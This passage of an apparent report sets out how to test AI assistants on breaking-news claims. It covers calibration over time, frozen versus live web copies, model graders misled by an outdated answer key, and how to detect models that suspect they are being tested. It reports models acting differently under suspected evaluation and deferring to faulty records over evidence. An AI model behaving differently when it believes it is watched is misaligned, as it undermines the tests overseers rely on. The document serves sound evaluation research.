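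About 84% of the claims were ambiguous at the earliest stage, so a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have been 84% accurate. The best of the 18 models, Qwen3-32B, did slightly worse, at 83%. Xu and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which gives each of the three answers equal weight. On that measure, the always-ambiguous model would get about 30%, while GPT-5.2 got 64%.

LiveFact also shows why testing at one stage isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B was 79% accurate at the earliest stage, and Xu and colleagues describe it as aware of uncertainty. But its accuracy was 50% on the day of the headline, when most claims could be decided, so it may have been calling too many claims ambiguous at every stage. GPT-5.2 was 81% accurate at the earliest stage and 76% on the day, which is much better evidence that a model responds to what it reads.

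A test of fresh claims needs a finer time scale because a lot can change in the first few hours. A tester could ask each question one hour, one day and three days after the claim appears, and again once good evidence has settled it. The table gives an invented example with one true and one false claim that look equally plausible at first. Each cell shows the probability an assistant gives to the true claim, then to the false one.

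| Assistant | One hour | One day | Three days | After resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates promptly | 50%, 50% | 80%, 20% | 95%, 5% | 99%, 1% | 0.07 |
| Waits for resolution | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.19 |
| Always says 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.25 |
| Believes every report | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 0.45 |

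Averaging over the four moments rewards an assistant for updating early. It also doesn't put the assistant behind the others for admitting ignorance in the first hour, when nobody could know the answer yet.

Early evidence is sometimes misleading, as it was when newspapers copied the false story about a Chinese cargo plane. An assistant that leaned towards that story on the first day would get a poor score even if it had read the available pages sensibly. The tester could also ask several people to read the same pages before anyone knows the outcome and state their probabilities. Comparing the assistant with this panel shows whether it weighed the evidence well. This comparison is also the only way to grade claims that never resolve.

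The tester should ask each question several times at each point in time, in separate conversations, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. In some runs, the tester should repeat the question when no new evidence has appeared, to check that the assistant isn't becoming surer just because time has passed. In others, the tester should continue the original conversation to see whether the assistant corrects what it said earlier.

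Asking an assistant for a probability can change what it does. When Kanaan and colleagues stopped asking models to rate each notice before acting, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Some runs should therefore use an ordinary question and have a grader judge how confident the answer sounds. Tests of agents also have to record actions. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false notices about schedules and venues an average credibility of 1.7 out of 7, but still acted on 48% of them.

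### Live web or frozen copy

A live test covers the whole product, including the decision to search. It could catch a failure like ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid, which a test that supplies the pages would miss. But nobody can repeat a live test, because the web has changed by the next day. To compare assistants fairly, a tester has to question them all at the same time, as Suzgun and colleagues did with six chatbots.

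A frozen copy of the pages from the first hour lets researchers test next year's model on the same material, but they have to save the pages during that hour. Searching later with a date filter doesn't work well, and recent cutoffs are only somewhat safer. El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the cutoff on 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 cutoffs, and on 27% for 2025 cutoffs.

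Date filters also remove pages they should keep, because they drop any page without a date, even if it was online at the time (*ForecastGym*, 2026). *ForecastGym* runs its searches at the moment of the test, saves the results and replays them later. This preserves the order of the results as well as the text. But a replay can return only the results of searches that were run at the time, so a tester should save results for many different queries, including some that don't mention the claim.

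*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that searches today's web and uses a language model to remove results that appear to contain later information. The system allows any query, but it can't restore the earlier version of a page that has changed.

The best arrangement is probably to run the test live and save everything the assistants retrieve, along with the results of the tester's own searches. The live run measures the products, and the saved copy allows later comparisons. The saved copy will be useful only for a limited time, because the outcomes will eventually appear in new models' training data.

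The tester should choose the claims before anyone knows which are true. Choosing afterwards would favour claims that resolved quickly and had a clear answer. Choosing beforehand can't guarantee equal numbers of true and false claims, but the tester can start with more claims than the test needs, select matched pairs after they resolve, and report the results for the full set too.

### Grading by models that don't know the news either

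A large test needs a language model to grade the answers, but the grader's training has usually ended before the event too, so it might mark a correct answer wrong. Giving it the settled answer mostly solves this. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, three models graded open answers against the correct ones, and all three agreed on 805 of 850. In *BlindToChange*, one author labelled 800 graded responses without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with the model on 794.

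But the answer key has to be up to date. Shah and colleagues gave four models a record of which technical standards had been replaced, but deleted half of the entries, so the record wrongly listed those old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught when given only the text of the two standards, and when given the faulty record as well.

| Grader | Texts only | Texts and faulty record |
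|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models had the evidence but mostly deferred to the record. A grader with an answer key from 9 a.m. could likewise approve an answer that had become false by noon. When warned that the record might be incomplete, all the models except Gemma again caught most of the invalid citations they had missed, but they also went back to flagging some that were still valid. It would be safer to date every entry in the answer key, update it before grading, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

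### News that looks like a test

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing the news, because they then know at once which claims are true. But a model may notice that the companies and places don't exist, suspect a test and behave differently. Xu and colleagues offer a partial check by replacing the names in real stories with fictional ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and measuring how often the model's verdict changes. A change may mean that the model relied on its memory of the real people or that the odd names made it suspicious, and testers can't tell which from this measure.

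Reading the model's reasoning may help show whether it suspects a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a grader to look for signs that a model thinks the user is testing it. The grader's instructions rule out weak signs, such as a remark that a web address containing the word "test" looks like phishing. A tester could use a similar grader and report the results with and without the cases where the model voiced suspicion. This would miss any suspicion the model didn't put into words.

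Tests built from real events need the same check. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treated genuine search results from 2026 as a simulation, although its final answers were usually reasonable. If a model does this during such a test, the tester should record it as a sign of false denial, because users who ask about the same events may get the same reaction.
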